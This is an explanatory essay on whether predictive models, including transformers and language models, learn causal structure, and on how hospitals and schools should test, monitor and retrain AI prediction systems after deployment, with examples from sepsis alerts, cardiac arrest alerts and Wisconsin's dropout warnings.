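In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether training on sequences leads to the right model in practice. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave valid directions between two points. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't and couldn't exist. When they forced detours at about 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from a network trained on the shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random wandering were much less affected, probably because their training data included what happens after a bad turn.

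In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems it had not seen. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted the network's force predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas resembled Newton's. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

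The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because such a program always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no law. In a broader and more convincing test, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets in which the answer depended on the planets' true state. These copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

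The difference between predicting an orbit and knowing the force matters once something changes the system. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and its star suddenly loses half its mass. Someone who fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions will predict another circuit, while someone using Newton's law will predict that the planet escapes.

#### The reply from Stanford

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure partly on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal codes for the bins captured their order only roughly. A network that represents positions badly can't accurately calculate distances or the forces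 that depend on them.

They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from its own errors. With the last 100 positions as input, the network predicted orbits well, but its internal values matched the shape of the ellipse much better than the force. When they allowed it only the last two positions, its internal values matched the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's position r follows

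r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions has to work out a in order to predict the third.

This shows that transformers can represent the force, but training for accuracy is still a concern. The network with the longer history fitted ellipses but made better predictions, so a developer comparing the two networks' errors would have chosen it. Liu and colleagues knew to limit the network to two positions because they knew Newton's law, but nobody has a comparable equation for sepsis. Their simulated planets also all orbited a star of the same mass, which makes the force easier to learn. They speculate that the network with the short history would do better in radically new situations.

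#### What prediction leaves out

Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello to find a likely reason for such failures. They trained networks to predict the moves of a million games, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The original training had required the networks to predict legal moves, and they seem to have learned little about the board beyond which moves it allows.

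Pretraining can still be very useful, even when it gives a transformer only an incomplete model of the game. In a new task about which colour had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

Evidence about language models is thinner. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with the force at ten of 450 time steps, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models also weren't told that the values were forces. All three could have quoted Newton's law of gravitation if asked, so the difficulty was recognising from the numbers that it applied.

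### Recalling, calculating and inferring

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models reasoned about causes or repeated causal claims from their training text. Matej Zečević and colleagues called them "causal parrots". The models tested in that debate are now obsolete. High scores couldn't have settled the question anyway, because a model can reach a correct causal answer either way.

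A question such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" mainly tests a model's recall. Recall is useful to a hospital, since a model that has learned the medical literature can list known reasons why doctors prescribe a drug. But a recalled claim is only as reliable as the studies behind it, and the Annenberg findings suggest that many authors overstate their claims.

Reasoning from a given graph is closer to algebra. To test it, someone could give a model the hospital's table twice, first with a graph in which severity influences the choice of treatment and then with one in which the drug influences severity. A model that adjusts for severity both times is applying a familiar procedure without using the graph. The arithmetic should be easy for any model that can run code, and a statistician can use the back-door rule to check whether the model chose the right formula.

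Inferring the graph from fresh data is hardest, and a fair test uses meaningless variable names so that models can't rely on recall. Zhijing Jin and colleagues built such a test in 2023. Models they trained on its questions did much worse when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the text, so the models had apparently learned shortcuts. Today's models may do far better, but even a perfect score would only mean that a model applies the rules of causal discovery correctly, and those rules can't eliminate any of the six possible graphs for the hospital's three variables.

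### Estimators trained on simulated causal systems

Another kind of pretrained model takes a table of records and returns an estimate of an effect. The best-known examples are Do-PFN, from Jake Robertson and colleagues, and CausalPFN, from Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues, both published in 2025. PFN stands for "prior-data fitted network", a network that trains on simulated datasets and then takes an entire real dataset as its input. In outline, the developers:

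1. Draw a random causal system ψ, with its own graph, equations and noise.
2. Simulate a table of records D, in which the system itself determines who gets the treatment.
3. Simulate the outcome y of another case with features x when someone sets the treatment to a.
4. Train the network to predict y from D, x and a, and repeat with a very large number of systems.

If q is the probability that the network assigns to the outcome, training minimises

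−E[ln q(y | do(a), x, D)]

and the best possible answer is

q(y | do(a), x, D) = ∫ p(y | do(a), x, ψ) p(ψ | D) dψ

This is an average over the simulated systems, weighted by each one's probability given the table. A user only has to supply the table, without fitting or tuning anything.

In simulated case studies, Do-PFN estimated effects accurately without receiving the causal graph. CausalPFN had the best average performance on several standard benchmarks, compared with estimators that researchers had to fit to each dataset. However, nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so these benchmarks combine real people's features with simulated outcomes. Their designers also made sure that the recorded features included every confounder. A good score therefore shows that an estimator works well when every confounder is recorded, but not that a hospital's data meets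 this condition.

The integral shows what happens when the table doesn't identify the effect. Suppose only two systems could have produced the hospital's table, and that the one in which severity is a confounder has weight w. The estimated change in deaths per 100 patients is then

−7w + 8.75(1 − w)

With w = 0.8 the drug appears to prevent almost four deaths, and with w = 0.5 it appears to cause about one. The two systems can produce identical tables, so data from more patients wouldn't show which is right. The weight w depends on the mixture of systems that the developers chose to simulate.

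CausalPFN trains on systems in which the recorded features include all the confounders, so in effect it sets w to 1. Do-PFN trains on more varied systems and can indicate uncertainty by returning a wide range of outcomes, but the range is reliable only if those systems include some like the real one. CausalFM, a successor from Yuchen Ma and colleagues, covers several settings, including one with an instrumental variable. The user has to know which setting applies, which is an identification assumption.

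These estimators could save an analyst much of the work of double machine learning, and the two approaches are easy to compare on the same data. But if frailty is missing from the records, both can be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement would not show that either is right.

### A language model that recommends treatment

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of doses. At each step, the system samples eight suggestions from this model, and a separate network trained on patients' outcomes picks one. Another language model writes an explanation after the dose is chosen, so the explanation can't influence the treatment, but it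 also isn't the reason the dose was chosen.

The outcome scale runs from −1 for death to +1 for survival, with a small discount for time. On 500 held-out patients from a US database, the policy scored 0.214 higher than the doctors' decisions in a doubly robust evaluation, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The original language model, without the extra training, scored lower than the doctors. At a hospital in Beijing, the policy's advantage was 0.058, and the interval included zero.

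The gain doesn't come from the language model, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced it with an ordinary numerical model that imitated doctors, the selection step again raised the estimated value. They describe the language model's contribution as an interface that clinicians can read.

The size of the gain is also hard to believe. Ignoring the discount, the policy's value of 0.881 corresponds to a death rate of about 6%, while 15% of the test patients died. Fitted Q-evaluation gave a difference about half as large. Some doubly robust estimates are impossible, including −1.498 for a policy that chose doses at random, when the lowest possible value is −1. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that few patients' treatment resembled the new policy, that doctors may have acted on unrecorded factors, and that their values are "not identified treatment effects". A hospital should be as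 cautious with this policy as with any other learned from records.

### What to delegate and what to check

A language model can do much of the preparation for a causal analysis. It can draft the target trial protocol, list possible confounders and negative controls, turn a doctor's account of a decision into a causal graph, and write the code. A competent reviewer can spot mistakes in these tasks. For each causal claim, the reviewer should open the cited study and check whether it was a trial. Asking the model to distinguish associations from effects may help, since some prompts reduced overstatement in the Annenberg study.

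The reviewer can also check where an answer came from by replacing the column names with letters. If the model's conclusion changes, it was using background knowledge about the variables, which may be correct but needs a source. Reversing an arrow in the graph should change the analysis whenever the back-door rule requires it.

The most promising use may be to recover confounders from doctors' notes. Pei and colleagues' policy used only structured measurements, and they suggest that a language model could contribute most by using notes and longer histories. A model might read thousands of notes and record which patients a doctor described as frail, so that an analyst could adjust for frailty. Like any other labels, these would need checking. The analyst would have to compare a random sample with a full chart review, separately for treated and untreated patients, because a model that missed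 frailty more often in one group would introduce a new bias.

Pretrained estimators can do the calculation once the analyst has defined the question, removed variables recorded after the treatment, and counted how many patients of each kind received each option. The analyst should also run a simple adjustment and investigate any large difference between the results.

The hospital should not rely on a language model to judge that no important confounder is missing. The model can suggest that doctors might have withheld the drug from frail patients, but if nobody recorded whether they did, the hospital has to ask the doctors.

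## Testing the decision before and after a system is put to use

Suppose the hospital has asked its doctors about frailty, corrected its analysis and now has a model it trusts. Switching the model on is an action too, and its effect depends on what staff do with the predictions. Old records can't show that effect, because the doctors in them made their decisions without the model.

### How a correct warning can cost lives

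In a hypothetical example, 200 patients with a serious disease all receive a burdensome treatment. A model correctly sorts them into two groups of 100. In the low-risk group 80% survive, and in the high-risk group 30% survive with the treatment but only 10% would survive without it. When the hospital introduces the model, doctors who see a high-risk warning decide that treatment is futile and withhold it, so 20 more patients die.

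The model's AUC nevertheless rises. Before the launch, 90 patients died and 110 survived. The chance that the model gave one of those who died a higher risk than one of the survivors, counting ties as half, was

(70 × 80 + ½ (70 × 30 + 20 × 80)) / (90 × 110) ≈ 0.75

After the launch, 110 die and 90 survive, and it is

(90 × 80 + ½ (90 × 10 + 20 × 80)) / (110 × 90) ≈ 0.85

A committee that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than ever.

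In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to cancer patients near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help most, while the model's predictions look as good as before. Such harm is plausible because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook.

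The paper proves that the AUC can't fall in such a case if everyone previously got the treatment, the treatment helps both groups, and the model restricts it to patients with a good outlook. This is true no matter how accurate the model was on the old records.

The reverse can also happen. If nobody had received the treatment before, and doctors used the warning to start treating the high-risk group, 20 more people would live and the AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.75. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the fall would lose those 20 lives again. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation, assuming two risk groups and a hospital that used to treat everyone alike:

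| Who got the treatment before | Who gets it with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, is somewhat more informative. In the first example, the model predicted that 70% of the high-risk group would die, and 90% did. But a model that saves lives also loses calibration. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after launch hasn't changed the outcomes of either group, so it was useless for deciding on treatment.

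### From silent running to a randomised trial

To learn whether a system helps, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Hospitals usually approach this in stages.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Whether data arrive in time; accuracy on current patients; the number of alerts | Whether staff would act on the alerts, and whether patients would benefit |
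| Before-and-after comparison | Whether outcomes changed after the launch | Whether something else changed them |
| Staggered introduction | Whether outcomes changed more at sites with the system than at sites still waiting for it | Whether the sites differed in other ways, especially if there are few of them |
| Randomised trial | The system's effect on outcomes where the trial took place | Rare harms, later effects and other settings |

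In silent running, the system makes live predictions that staff can't see. Nobody acts on them, so they can't alter the outcomes, and the AUC still measures accuracy under current practice. This stage often reveals ordinary faults, such as a laboratory result that reaches the system two hours later than expected from the old records. It also shows how many alerts would have come before doctors acted on their own suspicion, a measure on which the Epic sepsis model did poorly.

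A before-and-after comparison is easy to run, but other things change at the same time. University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* reports the fall in unexpected deaths after a Toronto hospital introduced CHARTWatch, a system that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating, on its general medicine ward. But when the researchers compared this change with the change in a control group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The 26 per cent figure may still be right, but the controlled comparison is better evidence and can't confirm it.

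A new alert can also change who receives a diagnosis. Suppose doctors used to diagnose sepsis in 100 patients a month, of whom 20 died. With the alert, they also diagnose 50 milder cases, two of whom die, as they would have without the alert. Mortality among patients with diagnosed sepsis falls from 20% to under 15%, although the alert has saved nobody. The hospital should therefore count deaths among all the patients the system monitors.

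With a staggered introduction, sites switch the system on at different times, preferably in random order, and researchers compare sites that have it with sites still waiting. This suits a hospital group that plans to install the system everywhere but can't do so at once. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* sets out the protocol for such a trial, which will test whether an alert reduces cardiac arrests on ordinary wards. The researchers also plan to record what staff do after an alert, such as moving a patient to intensive care early. If arrests don't fall, these records should help show whether staff ignored the alerts or acted on them without preventing arrests.

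The earlier pneumonia study couldn't show who would be safe at home, but a later one gives some evidence on a related decision. Nathan Dean and colleagues introduced a pneumonia decision tool in stages across hospitals in Utah. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool, while direct discharges home rose by 17%. The tool may have helped doctors identify patients who didn't need to be admitted, though it also guided other parts of patients' care.

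Randomisation can take place patient by patient, but a doctor who sees alerts for half of her patients may start to treat the other half differently. Many trials therefore assign whole wards or clinicians. The price is a larger trial, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has m patients and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

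times as many patients. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about twice as many. Staff can also undo the assignment, for example by moving the sickest patients to beds where the system is on.

### The TREWS sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and asks a clinician to evaluate each alert. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how Roy Adams and colleagues followed its use in five hospitals over two years. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity and symptoms, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of about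 19%.

This is better evidence than a good AUC, because it concerns deaths in patients whose doctors used the system. But the quick confirmations were not randomly assigned. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) rates the study at serious risk of confounding.

An invented example shows how confounding could produce the whole difference. Suppose confirming an alert quickly has no effect on whether patients survive. On well-staffed wards, 12% of patients with sepsis die and clinicians confirm 80% of alerts quickly. On understaffed wards, 20% die and clinicians confirm 40% quickly. With 1,000 patients on each kind of ward, mortality is 14.7% among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly and 18% among the others, a gap of 3.3 points.

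The real study adjusted for how ill patients were, so something other than recorded severity would have to create the gap. Its E-value is about 1.8, somewhat higher than for the learned vasopressin rule but too low to rule out a factor like staffing. Confounding could also work in the opposite direction if clinicians responded fastest to patients who looked sickest in ways the records missed.

The TREWS study compares fast and slow responses to an alert, but a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to know what would happen with and without it. Some patients whose alerts got a quick response might have received antibiotics just as quickly without any alert.

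*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a more recent study of a cardiac arrest alert, has the same weakness in a more severe form. It compares 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not. Cardiac arrests occurred in about 15 patients (1.06%) in the first group and about 31 (2.07%) in the second. Unless the analysis dealt with early arrests separately, this comparison also has immortal time bias, because a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond would be counted in the second group.

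Commentators sometimes overlook these limits. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial and credits much of the system's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design it. Their involvement may well have mattered, but the study had no control group of hospitals, so it can't show that it did.

### What randomised trials have found

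Few developers measure outcomes. Of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured more than diagnostic accuracy. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster treatment could plausibly reduce deaths, but this result doesn't show that fewer patients died.

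Two large trials reported fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes one with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A model analyzed each patient's electrocardiogram and alerted the physician if the predicted risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients, although the confidence interval barely excluded no effect.

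The other trial tested CONCERN, a system described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. CONCERN calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses check on a patient. The trial assigned the system by hospital unit and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, and stays were 11.2% shorter.

CONCERN is designed to use the sort of signal that made earlier models look like failures. A doctor who hasn't seen the patient can learn of a nurse's worry from a model that detects it, though the nurse learns nothing new. So whether a correlation is a shortcut depends on who receives the prediction. The signal is still fragile. The score would lose much of its meaning if a hospital began to require hourly checks for everyone, or if nurses changed their routine because they knew it affected the score.

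The latest large trial, published in June 2026, found no benefit in its main outcome from AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to review a clinician's notes during a consultation and flag possible problems in green, yellow or red. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the tool, and more than 9,600 patients took part. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients when clinicians had the tool and 2.0% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Independent clinicians who didn't know which group each record came from gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans from the group with the tool.

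The trial doesn't rule out an effect on patients. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference was at least 0.6 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a fall in failures of about a fifth or a rise of about two-fifths. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. The researchers estimate that detecting modest effects on deaths or hospital admissions might require more than 100,000 patients. Still, the result is a reason not to treat better-looking decisions as proof of better health.

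Results for sepsis alerts are also mixed. The review that covers CHARTWatch includes one randomised study by Shimabukuro and colleagues that found lower mortality and shorter stays, and one by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes they examined. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* distinguishes tools built into clinicians' work from those that only send alerts. Integration probably helps, but AI Consult was part of the clinics' record system and still didn't measurably change the main outcome.

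### Accurate warnings about school dropouts

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which middle-school students would not graduate from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using the records of about 215,000 eighth-grade students, who are typically 13 or 14. The system's predictions had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

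The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to estimate whether the labels helped anyone. The system labeled a student high-risk if an adjusted score fell below 0.785. Students just above and just below that cutoff were nearly identical, but schools were advised to help those below it first. A jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would therefore be an effect of the label.

Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The system may have had no effect, but it may also have had a substantial one, since five points is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method measures only the labels' effect on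 students near the cutoff, and it would miss any benefit that schools gave equally to students on both sides.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into useful help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. The state's data therefore can't show whether the help failed or was never given.

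The researchers also argue that identifying the students who needed help was not the main difficulty. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Among the 11% of students each model rated at highest risk, 61% of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the school-level model's group. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for students in either group, helping 11% of a year group of 65,000 produces about 360 more graduates whichever model is used.

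That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has shown. The school-level model also misses struggling students in successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this, and they caution against applying the result to places such as New York City, whose social and geographic make-up may be very different from Wisconsin's. Their main point is still persuasive, because five high schools out of more than 500 accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and officials could have found those schools without a model that uses over 40 features.

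The scores were also wrong by different amounts for different racial groups, which the overall AUC does not show. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the average predicted chance of graduating was around 35% for White students and close to 60% for the others. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached White students before equally at-risk classmates of other races.

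### Monitoring a system in use

A hospital can detect some changes before any outcomes arrive by tracking the age and diagnoses of its patients, the share of missing values, the distribution of scores and the number of alerts. Mayo Clinic Platform mentions the changing mix of patients during the covid-19 pandemic as one cause of such drift. If a system monitors 500 patients a week and normally flags 10% of them, chance alone would push the weekly count below 30 or above 70 less than once in 300 weeks. A week with 90 alerts therefore probably means that the patients or the data have changed.

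Staff behaviour is also visible immediately, and it matters because even an accurate alert can't help patients if staff ignore it. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

These checks miss a change in the relation between the features and the outcome. If a new strain of an infection caused the same symptoms but killed twice as many people, the scores would look normal. Only outcomes can reveal such a change, and they take time to accumulate. If a model predicts 10% mortality and the true rate rises to 12%, a hospital needs outcomes for about 1,850 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Schools have to wait years to learn whether an eighth-grader graduates.

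When outcomes change, the hospital still has to work out whether the system caused the change. It can introduce the system at some sites later than at others and compare them, or it can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as in Wisconsin. The second comparison takes little extra work if the hospital records every score, including those that trigger no alert.

### Retraining on data that the system has changed

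Once staff act on a model's predictions, its later training data include the results of those actions. In the 200-patient example, a model retrained after the launch would learn that 90% of the high-risk group die. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the new records would contain no treated high-risk patients to show that 30% could have survived.

A helpful system can also become less effective when it is retrained on outcomes it has changed. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of symptoms have a 30% risk of death, which prompt treatment reduces to 10%. The system sends an alert when the predicted risk exceeds 20%. The first model sends alerts for these patients, staff treat them promptly, and 10% die. A model retrained on these results predicts a risk of 10% and sends no alerts. Prompt treatment stops, mortality returns to 30%, and the next retrained model sends alerts again because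 it predicts the higher risk.

Wisconsin's system was open to this problem because the state trained new models every year on the five most recent groups of students with known outcomes. For the 2020–21 model, three of those five groups had been in eighth grade after schools began to receive scores. If the warnings worked, the new model would have underestimated the risk for students like those whom schools had helped. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) urges researchers to investigate and manage such effects, which computer scientists call performative prediction.

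Developers can limit the damage by recording every score, whether staff saw it, and what they did next. They can then use methods for estimating treatment effects to estimate what patients' risk would be under a fixed treatment, for example if no one were treated promptly. This requires some patients who had high scores but didn't receive the treatment, and there will be very few of them if staff follow the alerts. To get more, a hospital could randomly silence a small share of alerts for scores just above the threshold, where a missed alert is likely to matter least. This would be justified only with ethical approval and while the benefit of the alert is in real doubt.

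Whether to retrain a model after its accuracy falls depends on the cause. If a laboratory has changed its units, the developer should correct the data feed. If the disease has become more common but the model still ranks patients correctly, adjusting the predicted probabilities may be enough. Retraining makes sense when the relation between features and outcome has changed and the developer has enough new outcomes to learn it, from patients whose treatment can be accounted for. If doctors have a new treatment, the team needs to revisit the written statement of the decision. Every retrained version should run silently, without affecting care, before it replaces the old one, since models with equal test scores can behave very differently.

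### When to hand the case over

Before launch, the developer should write down when the system should not give a prediction. Reasonable reasons include a missing input that the model depends on, a patient from a group with too few training cases, and wide disagreement between several trained versions of the model. If the weekly checks show a sudden change across the hospital, someone on duty needs the authority to switch the system off without first proving what went wrong.

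Staff then need something to use instead. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a simple alert that one hospital used before TREWS. It appeared when a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction. A rule like this is cruder than a trained model, but staff can understand it and apply it by hand if the data feed fails. It also gives the hospital a baseline, and a model that doesn't improve on it in prospective use isn't worth maintaining.

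A person is the better choice when they can get information that the model lacks, for example by examining the patient or phoning the family. Giving a doctor the same incomplete record and a few seconds to look at it adds little. The hospital also needs enough staff time for these reviews. If 400 patients a day need a prediction and the system refers 5% of them to a person, someone must review 20 cases a day, which takes more than three hours at ten minutes each.

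Handing difficult cases to staff will make the model look more accurate, so the hospital should measure results for all its patients. Suppose the model keeps 90% of cases and is right in 95% of them, while staff are right in 70% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 92.5%. If staff working alone would have been right in 93% of all cases, using the model slightly lowers accuracy. Staff may also lose the skill of judging cases unaided if they rarely do it, so the hospital should have them practise working without the model before a failure forces them to.
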